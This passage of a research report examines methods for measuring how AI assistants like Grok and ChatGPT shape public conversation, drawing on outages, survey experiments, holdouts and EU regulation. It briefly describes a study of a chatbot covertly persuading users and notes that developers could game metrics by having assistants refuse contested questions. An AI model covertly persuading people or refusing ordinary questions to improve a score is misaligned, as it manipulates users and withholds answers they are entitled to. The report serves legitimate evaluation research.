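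No study appears to have measured public conversation during the three losses of access. The closest evidence concerns programming. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that Italian developers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by around half in the first two working days of Italy's ban, then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions increased. The ban may therefore have given researchers only a few days in which many Italians were without ChatGPT.

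A study of conversation during Italy's ban could compare posts from Italy with posts from Spain and France, using several months of earlier data to check that the three countries had followed similar trends. Location would be a better way to identify affected users than language, because some Italian-language posts come from people outside Italy. The researcher should choose the outcomes in advance. Post length, tone and the share of AI-written text could change within days, but positions on political issues probably wouldn't.

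Workarounds reduce the effect that such a study can detect. Suppose that 10% of people who post had been using ChatGPT to write and half of them find a way round the ban. Only 5% of posters lose access. If ChatGPT had been making their posts ten points more positive on some scale, the national average falls by just half a point (all these figures are invented). Dividing that change by the fall in use recovers the effect on those who lost access:

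0.5 / 0.05 = 10 points

This step requires a measure of how much use actually fell. The assistant's developer has this measure, but outsiders have to estimate it from surveys or a detector. The step also assumes that the ban affected conversation only by reducing use of the assistant.

That assumption is hard to defend when a scandal caused the withdrawal. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok because people were using it to make sexualised images of others without their consent. Users were angry about the images and argued about the blocks, so the tone of conversation would have changed even if nobody had lost access. Leaving out posts that mention Grok would help, but not if the argument spread to other subjects.

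Researchers could compare a scandal that led to a withdrawal with one that did not. In May 2025, for example, Grok kept replying while users argued about its references to "white genocide". If tone changed similarly after both scandals, the scandal would be a likelier cause than the withdrawal. For the national blocks, researchers would also need to establish whether the blocks stopped Grok's public replies on X or only access to its separate website and app.

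Stack Overflow banned users from posting AI text, but they could still consult ChatGPT privately, so the ban tests the effect of a rule against posting, not of losing the assistant. Other sites in the Stack Exchange network set their own policies at different times, so a researcher could compare sites that had already adopted a ban with those that hadn't yet. Sites with the most AI answers probably acted first, and moderators can't recognise every AI answer, so the study would need to check how much AI text each ban removed.

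Technical outages let researchers study an assistant's absence without an accompanying scandal, provided that neither heavy demand nor breaking news caused the outage. Each outage is short, but researchers could combine dozens and compare the affected hours with the same hours in neighbouring weeks. For Grok, they could also compare threads where users called on it during an outage with similar threads from just before. They could measure whether someone else answered the question, how long that took and whether the argument continued. Grok's brief suspension could be included with the outages.

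Estimates based on a withdrawal may also understate what an assistant has already changed. Participants in the word experiment kept using the chatbot's vocabulary after it was gone, and people in a country that loses ChatGPT for a month won't forget what they learned from it. A study could therefore find no effect during an outage even if the assistant had a large effect over the previous two years.

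Developers can create better conditions for research than these events provide. They often release features in some countries before others, but usually for legal or commercial reasons that may also affect public conversation. If a developer chose the order by lottery and published the dates, researchers would have an untouched comparison group, which they lacked for ChatGPT's launch.

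## Combining exposure counts with effects measured in experiments

Researchers don't have to wait for a launch or an outage to get a comparison group. They can create one in a survey by showing a piece of content to randomly chosen participants and comparing their answers with those of people who saw something else. The difference is the effect of one exposure. Multiplying it by the number of exposures on the platform, and adding up the results for every piece of content, gives an estimate of the total. The average effect per person is

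*I* = (1/*N*) Σ *v*ᵢ*e*ᵢ

where *v*ᵢ is the number of times people saw item *i*, *e*ᵢ is the average change that one viewing causes and *N* is the number of people in the population.

### Vaccine headlines on Facebook

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand used this method in *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (2024). Many people had blamed false stories on social media for low uptake of COVID-19 vaccines in the United States, and the team wanted to know how much such stories could have reduced it.

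VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes two survey experiments in which people said how willing they were to be vaccinated before and after seeing a post. In one, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. A single piece of misinformation lowered vaccination intentions by an average of 1.5 percentage points. The other experiment tested 90 widely shared articles on 10,122 people. The only rated quality of a headline that consistently predicted its effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was harmful. Once the researchers accounted for this, whether the headline was false made no significant difference.

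The 130 tested items were a small part of what Facebook users saw. The team used ratings from the public and language-processing software to predict the effects of 13,206 vaccine-related links from the first three months of 2021 (MIT Sloan, 2024). They then combined these predictions with Facebook's view counts.

Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 points per US Facebook user, according to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered them by 2.28 points, or 46 times as much.

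The smaller figure is easy to reproduce. Flagged links had 8.7 million views among about 233 million users, or 0.037 views per user. At 1.5 points per view, that lowers vaccination intentions by an average of about 0.06 points. To match the effect of the unflagged stories, each view of a flagged link would have had to lower intentions by about 61 points.

Flagged links were more persuasive per view, so the gap comes entirely from exposure. The unflagged stories must have had more than 46 times as many views, or over 400 million. A single *Chicago Tribune* headline, about a doctor who died two weeks after being vaccinated, had 54.9 million views.

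VaccineNation describes the estimate as a "lower bound" because the data left out videos, photos and text posts. The estimate could still be too high for the links it covers. People scrolling through Facebook may barely notice a headline that survey participants were asked to look at. A simple sum also gives a person's tenth sceptical headline as much effect as the first.

### Fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity

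For an assistant's public replies, *v*ᵢ is the number of views of a reply and *e*ᵢ is measured by showing such replies to survey participants. *@Grok Is This True?* reports a preregistered experiment of this kind with 1,592 people in the United States. Fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Participants' responses depended on their party when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

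An average from a balanced sample could therefore be wrong for Grok's real audience. Suppose a reply moves supporters of one party by 8 points and supporters of the other by 2. The average in a balanced survey is 5 points, but if 80% of the people who see the reply on X belong to the less responsive party, the average there is 3.2.

A chatbot's perceived politics don't always change its effect on people. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent* (2026) found that chatbots lowered trust in false headlines equally well whether or not people thought the chatbot shared their politics. Grok may be a special case because people also have opinions about Elon Musk.

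Some replies make beliefs less accurate. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's verdicts agreed with human fact-checkers' 54.5% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64.0% of the time, so a disagreement with them isn't necessarily an error by Grok. But in 13.6% of the posts that both assistants rated, one called the claim true and the other called it false, so at least one was wrong.

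*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent* found that wrong and inconclusive answers also changed people's trust in news. An evaluator should therefore add up the effects of correct and incorrect replies separately. If 80% of views are of correct replies that make beliefs 5 points more accurate, and 20% are of incorrect replies that make them 5 points less accurate, the average gain is 3 points per view. That average alone doesn't show that the assistant misled some people. The vaccine study suggests also including replies that are accurate but misleading, which a count of errors would miss.

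### Experiments on conversation itself

Experiments can also measure outcomes other than beliefs. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) measured what people wrote. They ran two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, in which groups of four or five spent ten minutes discussing whether healthcare should use AI. In some groups, a bot compared the discussion with a list of arguments collected from 66 experts. After two, five and eight minutes, it posted an argument from the list that nobody had mentioned.

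Groups with the bot raised an average of 16.2 distinct arguments in the first experiment, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. In the second, the averages were 16.2 to 17.4 with the bot, depending on how the researchers labelled it, and 15.4 without. The bot suggested three arguments per discussion, so participants taking up its suggestions could account for the whole gain. The bot didn't make participation more even, and in most versions of the second experiment participants felt that the discussion represented people's views less well.

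Another experiment placed 680 US participants in five-person groups on a simulated social media site and gave each group either one of four AI writing or discussion aids or no aid. Some of the aids led people to write more, but participants found the discussions less authentic and lower in quality. Both designs compare whole groups, so their results include the effect of one participant's AI-influenced comment on the others. A survey in which each person reads a reply alone can't measure that effect.

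*The Influence of the Vocal Few* (Donati and Song, 2026) tested how replies affect bystanders on a real platform. Donati and Song paid to show posts from a racial justice organisation to about a million Facebook users, and randomly varied whether the posts had no comments, supportive comments, opposing comments or one of each. Opposing comments raised the number of reactions, comments and shares by about 43%, while supportive comments had little effect. In a companion survey, opposing comments made attitudes less progressive and cut donations to the organisation by 7.2%.

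A researcher could use the same design to compare a Grok reply with a human reply that makes the same point, and to measure attention realistically. Without comments, about 0.25% of the people who saw a post clicked to expand it, and total engagement was about 0.5%. In the simulated feed in LSE's *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025), engagement with unlabelled posts was 57.5%, and fact-checking labels reduced it by 1.8 percentage points. The posts and measures differ, but a gap of more than a hundredfold suggests that people engage far more readily in surveys than when scrolling past an advertisement.

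Changing what people do is harder still. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with the moderators of seven large Reddit communities to invite users who had recently posted toxic comments to talk with a chatbot. About 12% responded, and 893 people took part. Many of the conversations went well, and 21% of participants reflected on their behaviour to some extent. Yet over the next month, their toxicity did not differ significantly from that of a control group who had agreed to take part but had no conversation. The chatbots used models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones might do better. Any effect would still have to be scaled down to account for the 88% of invited users who never replied.

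### Testing the product in ordinary use

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) directly test whether multiplying exposure by effect gives the right answer. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, the chatbot spent the next eight weeks arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used a normal chatbot throughout and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

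The single open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.034 for the eight weeks of covert persuasion. About 40% of participants in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even though the team added features to the site to encourage economic topics.

Low exposure explains only part of the difference. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If hearing the argument had moved each of those people as much as one open conversation did, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18 standard deviations. That is more than five times the effect the team found, even without accounting for the many people who heard the argument more than once.

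The main problem is probably that the exposures differed. In the covert conversations, the sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. Repetition didn't make up for this. The third of participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received 2.4 times as many persuasive arguments as the third with the fewest openings, but the effect on them was no larger.

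An evaluator therefore needs an experiment that matches the exposure being counted. Someone who glances at a short Grok reply to a stranger hasn't had a persuasive conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found conversations to be 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single AI-written message. Even the single message differs from a glanced-at reply, because it was written to persuade and its readers had agreed to read it.

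### How long the effect lasts

Survey experiments usually measure beliefs within minutes, so multiplying the measured effects by exposure counts describes people's views just after each exposure. Several teams have also questioned participants later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) had the longest follow-up, in which people were questioned again 5 to 10 months after they had discussed a UK policy with a chatbot. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) followed up five weeks after conversations about immigration, and *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) followed up after two months. Velez and colleagues ran a side experiment in which a chatbot gave a favourable view of social media, and repeated their questions three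 weeks later.

| | Immediate effect | Time until follow-up | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | 0.168 standard deviations | 3 weeks | 60% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Not comparable across chats | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.363 points on a 5-point scale | 5 weeks | 57% |
| *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* | About 20% less belief | 2 months | Effect still present |
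| Hackenburg and colleagues | 12.9 percentage points | Median 10 months | About 15% |

These figures come from different topics and models, so they don't form a single curve. Still, on policy questions, much of the effect had usually faded within about a month, and most of it within a year.

But an assistant keeps replying, and its new replies add effects as earlier ones fade. Suppose that each week's replies move average opinion by 0.1 points and that 80% of any effect survives from one week to the next, which leaves 41% after four weeks. The accumulated effect levels off at 0.1 / (1 − 0.8), or 0.5 points. An evaluator should therefore state whether an estimate covers one week's replies or the accumulated effect of many weeks' replies.

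### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assistant gives the same verdict on one false claim in thousands of threads. On a platform with 100 million users, 5 million people see these replies four times each, for a total of 20 million views. In a survey experiment, reading one reply lowers belief in the claim by 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Simply multiplying views by the effect per view and dividing by the number of users gives 20 million × 5 / 100 million, or an average drop of 1 point per user.

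| Assumption | Average effect per user |
|---|---|
| People read every reply, each reading adds 5 points and nothing fades | 1.0 |
| Only the first reply a person reads has an effect | 0.25 |
| People read 10% of the replies they are shown | 0.10 |
| 36% of the effect remains a month later | 0.36 |
| The real audience responds half as much as survey participants | 0.50 |
| All four changes together | 0.015 |

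Multiplying the four reductions together would give 0.0045 points. This is too low because people who skip 90% of replies rarely read more than one, so it matters less that only the first one they read has an effect. The chance of reading at least one of four replies is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, which makes 1.7 million readers. After fading and the weaker response, the average effect across all users is 0.015 points.

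Under more generous assumptions, people read half of the replies, every reading counts in full, 60% of the effect remains after a month, and the audience responds as survey participants do. The average effect is then 0.30 points. A fair summary is that the replies lowered belief by 0.015 to 0.30 points a month later. This twentyfold range reflects the chosen assumptions and isn't a confidence interval. The real audience could also respond more strongly than survey participants, which would raise both ends.

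An average over all users can make a concentrated effect look trivial. Averaged over only the five million people who saw the replies, the range is about 0.3 to 6 points.

### Effects that pass from person to person

The product includes only a reply's effect on the people who see it. In the Sanders thread, users repeated Grok's false claim in their own words, and the calculation would leave out anyone they convinced who had not also seen Grok's reply. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,265 people designed to capture such effects. The experiment placed a language model in a network of participants and examined their beliefs and whom they chose to connect with.

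If an assistant's reply attracts many responses, the platform may also show the whole thread to more people. Multiplying the exposure count by the measured effect would include the extra views of the assistant's reply but miss the extra views of everyone else's comments.

Other omitted effects work in the opposite direction. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected participation in Community Notes from the three months before Grok's introduction on X. In the three months afterwards, requests for notes, contributors, notes written and ratings all fell below the projection. Such a short trend can't rule out other causes. But if Grok did displace notes, some of the accuracy its fact-checks added would have replaced accuracy that volunteers would otherwise have supplied, and the product would overstate the net gain.

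### Why the product is still useful

The method is easier to defend for comparing types of content than for measuring their absolute effect. If Facebook users pay a tenth as much attention to headlines as survey participants do, both vaccine estimates should be a tenth as large, but unflagged stories would still have 46 times the effect of flagged ones. An evaluator could similarly compare an assistant's correct and incorrect replies, or its replies before and after a change to its instructions. Comparing public replies with private chats would be riskier, because people probably read answers to their own questions much more carefully.

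Rough estimates of persuasiveness can also be good enough when exposure varies widely. Hackenburg and colleagues note that, across digital content, exposure tends to vary far more than the effect of each exposure. A twofold error in *e*ᵢ would not have changed which kind of vaccine story mattered more.

The method can also show when a claim about an assistant's direct influence is implausible. In the worked example, even if people had read every reply and forgotten nothing, the average effect would have been 1 point. Someone who claimed the replies had lowered belief by 10 points across the platform would have to explain how the other 9 points spread from person to person, or why the survey understated the effect of reading a reply by a factor of ten.

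## Using these measures in societal-impact evaluations

A societal-impact evaluation examines how an AI system affects people and institutions once it is in use. Pre-release testing examines the model itself, usually by scoring its answers to a fixed set of prompts. Testers could learn before release that an assistant misdates, say, one news photograph in ten, but not how many people would repeat the wrong dates, as users did with Grok's answer about the Gaza photographs.

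*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes base-level evaluations, which measure properties of a model, from people- and society-level evaluations, which measure effects such as changes in trust or inequality. The review examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 later sources, mostly by third parties. It covered seven base-level subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. Even on these subjects, developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial. Effects on public conversation belong to the people and society level, which the review did not cover.

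### Legal duties to assess effects on public debate

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes the most direct duty. Once the European Commission designates a platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU as "very large", the company that runs it must assess the risks the service creates. These include "actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes" (quoted in Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The company must also reduce these risks, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. The Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

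The Act leaves companies to decide how to measure effects on civic discourse, and they have published very little. *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by the European civil society groups Liberties and EPD, examined the reports published in late 2025 for seven services, including Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X. It found no baseline figures, amplification rates or counterfactual analysis. X's report discussed a broader set of risks than most, but X also disclosed no figures outsiders could use to check whether its safeguards worked.

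The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, hasn't filled the gap. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the Board's first report for not showing which sources support which claims. The Board also considered only risks that had materialised, although the Act covers foreseeable ones too. A new assistant has no history of harm, so a review like this would miss its risks.

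Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the 2026 reports discuss generative AI much more than earlier ones. X acknowledged that AI features can make fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but mostly treated the risk as coming from content made elsewhere. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026. To turn that count into a prevalence estimate, an evaluator would need the total number of videos and the error rates of TikTok's labelling.

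The duty will soon apply to a general-purpose assistant. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine and Reddit as a very large platform, and gave them until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the decision rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. They argue that chat could also count as a "related system" that OpenAI must assess, though it is unsettled whether the duty extends to chats that don't search the web. Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, considers the designation defensible and expects its consequences to depend on how the Commission applies it. If ordinary chat falls outside the duty, OpenAI could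 assess how ChatGPT cites news sites but ignore the arguments and drafts it gives people who later post in public.

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers of the most capable models must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that providers must also consider other risks, including harm to democratic processes, and write scenarios of how each identified risk could arise in the real world. But the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to models, not to the systems that companies build with them. The same model would reach very different audiences through public replies on X and through a private app, so persuasion experiments suit the code better than view counts or cascades do.

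### Monitoring what people post about an assistant

Developers' own reports mostly describe use. An OpenAI study, for example, found that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, argue that a usage share like this can't fully show the size of an impact. They studied 137,154 posts on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum between December 2022 and November 2025, used software to identify recurring themes, and modelled each theme's share of posts as

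λ(*t*) = β₀ + Σ γⱼ max(0, *t* − τⱼ)

Here τⱼ is the date of one of twelve major model releases and γⱼ is the change in slope at that date. If a theme is steady at 2% of posts and γⱼ is 0.01 percentage points per day, the theme reaches 3% after 100 days.

Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support and about emotional attachment to it began to rise soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Dai and colleagues also built a monitoring method, PuLSE, that could have detected the rise by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the problem.

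PuLSE works well for flagging changes, but it gives weaker evidence that a particular release caused them. The model allows a trend to bend only at release dates, and OpenAI's releases came about every 86 days on average, so a bend with another cause would usually fall within a few weeks of a release. Forum posts also reflect what users consider worth posting, which can change while their use of ChatGPT stays the same. Dai and colleagues say that explicitly causal claims would require a more formal analysis.

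Their study measures conversation about ChatGPT. An evaluator could use the same method to track themes in political forums before and after an assistant is updated, which would come closer to measuring the assistant's effect on public conversation. None of the frameworks above requires such tracking or any estimate of *Y*(0).

### Who holds which data

Developers have the chats and know which version of the assistant wrote each answer. Platforms have view logs, ranking decisions and deleted posts. Outside researchers mostly have samples of public posts.

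In 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system it built to study conversations with Claude without having staff read them one by one. An AI model extracts features of each chat, such as its topic and language. Clio then groups similar chats, and a model summarizes each group, leaving out personal details. Clio drops groups with too few users, so analysts see only summaries and totals for larger groups.

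Clio could estimate how often people ask Claude to draft a social media post or explain a policy, but it could not show what they publish afterwards. As Migliarini and colleagues note, chat collections like these contain no audience or engagement data. Clio's minimum group size, which protects privacy, could also hide a rare false answer. If an assistant gave that answer to 20 people, the problem would look negligible in the chat logs even if one of them had a million followers.

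Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a legal route to platform data. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) set out the conditions. Researchers may obtain publicly accessible data from a designated service if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can protect the data. For non-public data, they must also belong to a research institution and apply through a national regulator. The regulator normally has 80 working days to send the company a request or explain why it won't. Researchers may then receive a copy of the data or analyse it in a secure environment from which they can't remove it.

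Researchers could use this route to ask X how many different people saw Grok's replies. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take traffic from news sites. But Article 40 covers only designated services and research on risks in the EU. A study of a brief outage would also depend on the company keeping its logs until the regulator had processed the application.

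Researchers have found it particularly difficult to get data from X. Pingen reports in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* that the Commission fined X in December 2025 partly because its terms banned scraping and its application procedures hindered research. According to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), X has since promised to give eligible researchers free access to public data and end the contractual ban on scraping, and has until about January 2027 to do so. The Board for Digital Services judged the plan insufficient, chiefly because of its audit measures.

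These limits also make published results hard to check. Migliarini and colleagues, for example, released the identification numbers of the posts they studied, but not the text. Another team has to download the posts from X again and can't recover any that users have since deleted.

Even with full access to each company's data, researchers would mostly be unable to trace how private chats influence public posts. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT about a proposed tax and later repeats its argument on X. OpenAI has the chat and X has the post, but the two datasets share no identifier, and matching them by wording would miss a paraphrase. SpaceX comes closest to having both kinds of data because it owns Grok and X, but it couldn't trace a Grok chat's influence if the user posted on Reddit or told a friend who then posted.

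Volunteers could let researchers link chats to public posts by donating their chat histories and naming their public accounts. Dai and colleagues note that researchers have already collected chats through donations. Volunteers may differ from other users, and knowing that someone will read their chats may change what they ask. Even so, a panel of volunteers would provide some of the few direct observations of claims moving from chats into public posts.

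### A specimen evaluation

Suppose a company's assistant answers publicly on a large platform when users tag it. The government has proposed a new tax, and several false claims about it are circulating. An evaluator wants to know whether the assistant's public replies change the share of posts in one country that repeat those claims over eight weeks. The main comparison is between the conversation with those replies and the same conversation without them, with all other sources still available.

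| Measure | Data needed | Comparison | Uncertainty to report | Strongest claim allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure counts | Views and unique viewers of each reply | Other posts in the same threads | Missing screenshots and private copies | This many people had a reply about the tax on their screens |
| Detection of AI text | Posts long enough to classify, plus recent test texts | Similar posts from before ChatGPT | Detector errors and the share of posts too short to test | AI wrote about this share of longer posts about the tax |
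| Centrality | Threads sampled regardless of the assistant's presence | Other accounts in the same network | Changes in rank under other definitions of a link | Users called on the assistant more than on any other account |
| Cascades | Times and counts for each post | Posts with the same earlier growth and no reply | Results for false reply dates, and outside events | Posts spread less after a reply than similar posts did |
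| Model-based removal | Interaction network and view-based weights | A model without the assistant, with and without substitutes | Range of results across assumptions | Under these assumptions, removal would change the share by this range |
| Natural experiment | Outage times and surrounding posts | The same hours in neighbouring weeks | Confidence interval and workarounds | Losing the assistant for those hours changed the share by about this much |
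| Exposure combined with experimental effects | Views by audience and a survey experiment | Participants who saw other content | Sampling error, attention and fading | The direct effect on viewers probably lies in this range |
| Random holdout | Assignment records and every later post | Threads with randomly withheld replies | Confidence interval and spillover | Replies changed the share in these threads by about this much |

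The evaluator doesn't need to complete every row. If 40,000 of a platform's 20 million users in the country saw the replies, that is 0.2% of users, which is too few for a large direct effect across the whole platform. The evaluator could then concentrate on the groups who saw the replies or on claims that spread beyond those groups. If the replies reached half of all users, a random holdout would be worth running.

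Disagreement between rows can also be useful. If the effect in the holdout is larger than predicted from the survey experiment, the replies may be spreading from person to person, or people may pay more attention to them than the evaluator assumed. None of the rows covers the assistant's private chats. Measuring their effect would require a volunteer panel or a staggered launch.

### Leaving some calls unanswered

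In a random holdout, the platform randomly chooses which threads get no reply from the assistant. It should choose when someone first calls the assistant, so that both groups contain threads in which somebody wanted an answer. This removes the main source of confounding in studies of Grok, which is that users bring it into arguments already under way.

The lottery should assign whole threads rather than individual users, because a thread held out for one user could still contain the assistant's reply to another. The evaluator should also keep every thread in its original group, even if users in a held-out thread consult another assistant. Dropping those threads would remove many of the most heated arguments from the held-out group only.

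A holdout could be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ at the usual 5% significance level, when nearly all other threads serve as the comparison, an evaluator needs about

*n* = (2.8σ / δ)²

held-out threads, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome between threads. If the share of replies repeating a false claim has a standard deviation of 30 points (invented), detecting a one-point effect takes about 7,100 held-out threads. Grok was posting about 314,000 replies a day in autumn 2025, and about a fifth of its interactions were fact-checks. Withholding 1% of replies would therefore supply more than 600 suitable threads a day if each call came from a separate thread, and the trial would take less than two weeks.

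When X can't or won't answer every call to Grok, it could choose some of the unanswered ones at random and record which. Users might barely notice, because Grok already left 38% of calls unanswered in Mei and colleagues' sample.

### Interference between threads and regions

People read more than one thread. Someone who sees a correction in one may stop repeating the claim in another where the assistant stayed silent, and the holdout will then understate the effect. Assigning whole regions reduces this problem, but costs precision because people in the same region share news and politics. The number of people is in effect divided by

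1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of people per region and ρ is the correlation between people in the same region. With 40 regions of 10,000 people and a ρ of just 0.01, the divisor is about 101. The 400,000 participants provide about as much information as 4,000 independent ones.

A two-stage lottery can measure the spillover. The platform first randomly assigns some regions to get no replies and others to get replies in half of their threads, then randomly chooses those threads. In a hypothetical example, 20% of posts repeat the false claim in regions without replies. In the other regions, the figure is 15% in answered threads and 17% in unanswered ones. Comparing answered and unanswered threads within those regions gives an effect of two points. Compared with regions without replies, the claim is five points less common in answered threads and, because of spillover, three points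 less common in unanswered ones.

Assigning the assistant by region also captures changes that randomizing by thread would miss, such as volunteers losing interest in Community Notes because an assistant is available. Posts still cross regional borders, so the evaluator should group places whose residents interact most with each other.

### Staggered launches, logged updates and registered plans

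When a company staggers a launch by lottery, regions still waiting serve as the comparison for those that already have the assistant. Regions that got the assistant earlier make a poor comparison because its effects there may still be growing. Suppose the effect is one point in the month of launch and grows by one point each month. Region A gets the assistant in January and Region B in March. Between February and March, the effect rises from two points to three in A and from zero to one in B. Both rise by one point, so difference-in-differences gives an effect of zero for B's launch. Comparing only with regions that don't yet have the assistant avoids this error, but none remain once the launch is complete. The company should therefore leave enough time between stages for the outcomes to change.

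Companies update assistants more often than they launch them. A public log would record when each change to the model or its system prompt was made, what the change was, and what share of users had received it. Better still, the company could run the old and new versions side by side in randomly chosen threads for a week. That would directly compare the two options a developer has when deciding whether to keep an update.

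A log alone doesn't provide a comparison, as data on moderation shows. In *The Big Ban Theory*, Cerulli, Cima and colleagues (2026) compiled posts from before and after 25 interventions on Reddit, keeping only users who had posted at least ten messages in the community during the previous three months. After Reddit restricted access to r/The_Donald, 24% of those users didn't post there in the next three months. In r/AskReddit, where the intervention removed individual posts but left the forum open, 20% didn't. The communities differ, but ordinary turnover could explain much of the loss of users in r/The_Donald.

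Cerulli and colleagues' way of organising the data would suit studies of assistants well. When a ban closed a community, they collected the affected users' posts elsewhere from before and after the ban. After an assistant is withdrawn, researchers could use similar records to see whether arguments had ended or moved elsewhere.

Evaluators can also prepare for planned interruptions, such as maintenance or the retirement of a feature, by registering the outcomes, comparison group, time window and rules for excluding posts beforehand. Without a registered plan, a team that tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result when nothing has changed. A company could help by telling researchers about the interruption several weeks ahead, although telling users as well might lead them to switch early.

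### Consent

Dai and colleagues' university classed their work as not involving human subjects, partly because they didn't intervene in the forum. A holdout does intervene, because it changes what people see, including bystanders who never called the assistant. The company can't realistically ask each bystander for consent.

The intervention is fairly mild because it withholds a reply rather than inserting a misleading one. The platform could tell users that it leaves a small random share of calls unanswered, let them opt out, and publish the results. An independent ethics board should review the plan. Some calls should always get an answer, such as questions about medical emergencies, natural disasters or how to vote. Excluding them before the random selection keeps the comparison fair, though the evaluator then can't measure the assistant's effect in those threads.

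Linking private chats to public posts requires explicit consent, because the combined record could reveal much more about a person than either part alone. Researchers could reduce the risk by matching volunteers' data in a secure environment and keeping only the resulting counts.

### Gaming, self-assessment and harm

Companies may learn to improve a score without improving their assistants. A developer under pressure to reduce false claims could make its assistant refuse contested questions. One that wants a lower exposure count could have users press a button to see answers privately instead of posting them in public threads. Evaluators can make this harder by reporting refusals and private answers alongside the main result, and by registering some outcomes that the company doesn't see until the trial ends. A holdout is harder to manipulate than a view count because the company would have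 to change what happens in the threads, but a company that knew about the trial could still behave differently while it ran. Small holdouts that run all year would reduce the incentive to do so.

Developers would also be evaluating themselves. Reuel and colleagues' interviews suggest that this is a valid concern, since developers gave disclosures low priority unless they helped with product adoption or compliance. But outsiders can't withhold an assistant's replies, so it would be sensible for independent researchers to register the plan, generate the random assignments and analyse the results in a secure environment, while the company carries out the assignments. Audits under the DSA show that outside reviewers can reach unwelcome conclusions. Scott and Jahangir report that Pornhub's auditor rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub again refused to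 introduce site-wide age verification, so an independent finding may also need a regulator willing to act on it.

An assistant can have a large influence without doing harm. If it persuades thousands of people to stop repeating a false claim, the effect is large and probably good. The duty under the EU's Digital Services Act concerns negative effects, so an evaluator has to report whether each change is good or bad as well as how large it is. An assistant may have both kinds of effect, for example if its replies make threads more accurate but discourage people from posting, and measurement can't determine which matters more.

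The size of an effect is useful to know even before anyone has found harm. If a holdout shows that an assistant's replies reduce false claims by five points, a faulty update might increase them by a similar amount. Regulators would have good reason to demand faster error reports and more careful testing of updates from the company behind that assistant than from one whose assistant had no detectable effect.
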